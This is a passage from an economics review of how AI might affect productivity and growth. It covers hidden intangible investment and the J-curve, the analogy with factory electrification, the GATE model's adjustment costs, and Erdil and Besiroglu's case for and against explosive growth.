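The multiplier is the total value created, both recorded and hidden, per dollar of recorded investment. The investment share is recorded investment in the technology as a fraction of output. In this illustration, the multiplier is 5 and the investment share is 2 percent.

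| Stage | Growth of investment | Growth of capital stock | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 10% | 0.8 points too low |
| Later | 3% | 8% | 0.4 points too high |
| Steady growth | 4% | 4% | Correct |

Hidden investment can therefore be large without distorting measured growth. Firms have spent heavily on research and development for decades, for example, and this investment grows at about the same rate as the stock it adds to.

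The multiplier comes from stock market valuations. If a company with an extra dollar of software is worth several dollars more to investors, the excess is an estimate of the hidden assets that go with the software. Using this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would put the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official figure. If that gap had built up evenly over 25 years, official growth would have been about 0.6 percentage points a year too low. Such a gap can explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if the annual error grew when the slowdown began.

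Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, apply the method to listed companies in five countries between 2006 and 2020. They find that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software alone, and by up to 1.6 points when research and organizational capital are included. The errors in France, Germany, Britain and Japan were much smaller. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese companies have been reluctant to reorganize, and that they rely on software developed at American firms' expense.

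Stock prices are a doubtful measure of hidden assets because investors also pay more for a company that has market power or that they are too optimistic about. The method would count both as software-related investment, and this mistake is most likely with American technology companies. Bounfour's team also had no software figures for individual companies, so it multiplied each company's total assets by the average software share in its industry. The difference between the United States and the other countries is probably more reliable than the figure of 1.4 points.

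People can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing productivity figure, but it is testable because the hidden investment has to produce returns eventually. If firms are now building valuable AI-related assets, measured productivity should later grow faster than true productivity. If it never does, the investment was not worth much.

### How factories switched to electricity

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners packed the machines around the shafts, often on several floors. When they switched to electricity, many owners at first just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. The larger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without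 stopping the rest.

All this required a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the power for US factory machinery in 1899 and roughly half by 1920. That increase of a little over two percentage points a year is about what we would expect if owners electrified only when they replaced a plant and plants lasted 45 to 50 years. The big productivity gains in manufacturing came in the 1920s.

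The comparison with factory electrification helps explain why early gains from AI may be small, because an AI model added to an unchanged procedure resembles the large electric motor that turned a factory's old shafts. It is a poor guide to how long adoption will take, since AI runs on computers that most offices already have and firms do not need to wait for a building to wear out.

### What companies report

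Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over three years.

This is good evidence against large gains at the typical company, but it is a weak test of the forecasts made in 2024. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7 percent over ten years works out to about 0.2 percent over three, too little for any executive to notice. Even Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent works out to only 2 percent over three years.

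The national figures look better, with US labour productivity up 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Both results can be right if a few large companies account for most of the gains. For example, if the tenth of companies that noticed an effect produced a quarter of output and became 8 percent more productive, national productivity would rise 2 percent over three years. Another possible explanation is the J-curve, in which the other companies are still paying for changes that will help later. The survey is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with AI being of little use to those companies.

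### GATE: automation with investment costs

Epoch AI's *GATE* model combines AI development, automation and investment in one simulation. In the first part, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. This spending produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

The second part describes how computing leads to automation. Computing used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and computing used to run the trained models determines how many digital workers there are. Running a model for longer can partly replace training. In one example, using 100 times as much computing to run a model improves its abilities as much as a training run ten times as large.

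The third part is the production function:

Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

T combines all labour tasks, whether people or AI do them, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. K is physical capital, F is an input in fixed supply such as land, and α and μ are the cost shares of K and F. TFP (A) stays constant, so AI raises output only by adding digital workers, which makes it worthwhile to add capital. As AI takes over more tasks, labour becomes an input that investment can expand, and growth approaches that of the Y = AK economy in Aghion and colleagues' model. AI's discoveries in medicine or materials have no effect in this version.

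In the simulation, a planner who can foresee the future chooses how much to invest to make consumption as valuable as possible over time. The result is therefore the best outcome under the simulation's assumptions, and real investment could be much lower. Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and investors do not know how much computing power automation will require. Optional settings add each of these problems to the simulation.

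GATE makes fast expansion expensive. To install an amount I of new capital, the economy has to spend

I + a × I²/(2K)

The parameter a is roughly the number of years in which the capital stock could double without serious extra costs. If a is two years, expanding the stock by 5 percent in a year adds 5 percent to the cost per machine, and expanding it by 30 percent adds 30 percent. The model treats computing similarly, because a sudden rise in demand for chips leads to shortages along the supply chain.

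We can work out how sensitive growth is to this parameter when machines do all the work. Let g₀ be the growth rate without adjustment costs and g the rate with them. Leaving out depreciation,

g + (a/2) × g² = g₀

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, considers an economy in which money spent on machines takes an average of D years to produce working machines. This delay leads to the equation above with D in place of a/2, so a cost parameter a of two years slows growth by the same amount as an average delay of one year.

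| Growth without friction | a = 2, or a 1-year delay | a = 6, or a 3-year delay | a = 20, or a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 30% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 100% | 62% | 43% | 27% |

The delay in the drug example only postponed the benefits, because a new drug does not help to produce the next one. A delay in building machines also lowers the growth rate for as long as growth comes from using machines to produce more machines.

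Neither friction caps growth. At high rates, growth rises with the square root of g₀, so doubling growth requires quadrupling g₀. If machines keep improving, growth still accelerates without limit. That remains true in the fully automated economy of Aghion and colleagues with φ at −2, although the explosion comes later.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a delay small enough to ignore, compared with their other uncertainties, if it cuts growth to about 60 percent of its frictionless rate. That is reasonable if the question is whether growth will speed up, but the delay matters for whether growth becomes explosive, which they define as at least 30 percent a year. With a three-year delay, an economy would need a frictionless rate of 57 percent to reach that threshold. Their equation also assumes that part of every investment starts working immediately. If every project took exactly three years,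 a frictionless rate of 100 percent would fall to 35 percent, rather than the 43 percent their equation gives.

The fixed input F sets a ceiling on output in GATE because the model holds TFP constant and limits how efficient chips and software can become. Adding machines to the same land brings smaller and smaller returns, until investment only replaces what wears out. The ceiling depends on F's cost share, μ. If machines do all the work, their efficiency has reached its limit and investment starts at six times depreciation, output could grow about sixfold with μ at 50 percent, 1,300-fold at 20 percent and 600 trillion-fold at 5 percent.

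At land's actual share of around 5 percent, the ceiling is too high to matter because the formula uses a σ of one between land and everything else. The 20-fold limit calculated earlier used a σ of 0.5. How easily an economy can substitute other inputs for a scarce one matters much more than whether the scarce input's supply is fixed.

GATE covers the physical side of deployment but leaves out most of the organizational side. In the model, AI can start a task as soon as there is enough computing to do it at a reasonable cost, without anyone having to redesign a procedure, train staff or wait for a regulator. If those steps take years, automation comes too early in GATE, whatever the value of *a*.

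### Erdil and Besiroglu on explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI could do most or all human work. One of their arguments for explosive growth does not depend on new ideas. If a digital worker costs $15,000 and people save 20 percent of output, adding digital workers and capital is enough for growth of 30 percent a year. The $15,000 figure is based on 2023 chip prices and an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs 10^16, each digital worker costs ten times as much, and people would have to save their entire income to get the same growth. The figure also leaves out the cost of robots. However, computing keeps getting cheaper, which would lower the cost of a digital worker.

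They then consider nine objections. They take regulation, scarce physical inputs and slow automation seriously but call each "unlikely" (a 10 to 33 percent chance) to prevent explosive growth.

Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the use of copyrighted data or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because the economic and military gains from AI would be enormous and training costs keep falling. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s.

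That example is about stopping a technology from spreading abroad. Rules on its use at home are easier to enforce, because hospitals and banks are visible and can lose their licences. Drug trial requirements have survived for decades even though faster approval would be worth a great deal to manufacturers. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, regulation or slow adoption may keep people doing work that AI could do. If that work is essential and hard to replace, a few national rules could matter more than a failed global ban on training.

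On physical inputs, the review notes that cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Output could therefore grow 67-fold without more efficient land use, enough for 16 years of growth at 30 percent. For machines and buildings, the precedent is China, whose economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached 15 percent at its peak. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate. But China could buy machines and copy methods from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do. AI would have to make up for that by speeding up construction and manufacturing.

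Slow automation is the most convincing of the three objections. If output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, it grows only 12 percent a year on average. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that estimates of the computing needed for different tasks point to a transition of 40 years at most. They add that growth would surge near the end even if automation were steady, because the last tasks hold back all the others. If AI took over 1 percent of today's tasks every year and did them at unlimited scale, with σ at 0.5, output would grow 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent when half the tasks were left and more than 30 percent once only 8 percent were left.

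The surge depends on AI taking over the same number of tasks each year right to the end. Past automation did not work that way, according to the ChatGPT estimates that Jones and Tonetti use.

| Period | Human share of tasks | Points lost per year | Fraction of remaining tasks lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–75 | 67% to 45% | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 45% to 28% | 0.7 | 1.9% |
| 2000–23 | 28% to 19% | 0.4 | 1.7% |

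The number of tasks lost each year fell by more than half, but the fraction of remaining tasks lost each year hardly changed. If that pattern continues, the same calculation gives steady growth of about 3.5 percent a year and no surge, though a general-purpose AI might break the pattern.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, given AI that can do nearly all tasks, and they consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonable. If the three objections were independent, the chance that at least one held would be between 27 and 70 percent. They argue that the chance is lower because the objections tend to hold or fail together. An AI that is good at solving problems would find ways around several bottlenecks, and a higher σ than expected would weaken all the arguments about work that stays human.
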